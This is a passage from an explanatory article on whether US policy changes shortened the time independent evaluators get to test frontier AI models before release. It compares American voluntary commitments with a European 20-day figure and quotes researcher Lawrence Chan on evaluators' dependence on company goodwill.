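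The change in policy could still have mattered by removing pressure on companies to lengthen their tests. In 2024 the White House at least said that it expected companies to meet their safety commitments. If the 2023 executive order had stayed in force, officials might have asked for minimum testing periods, and evaluators given only days of access would have had someone in government to complain to. This is the strongest argument for blaming policy, and the figures can't rule it out because they don't show how long the tests would have been under a different government.

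Evidence from Europe suggests the effect wasn't large. The European Commission published its 20-day figure in July 2025, but no documented window for a model released after GPT-5 was longer than nine business days. A written standard with a number didn't keep windows long, so the old American commitments, which had no number, would probably have done less.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan puts more weight on the lack of a binding rule under both presidents than on the change of president in January 2025. Companies let evaluators in voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side." He sees short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks as consequences of that.
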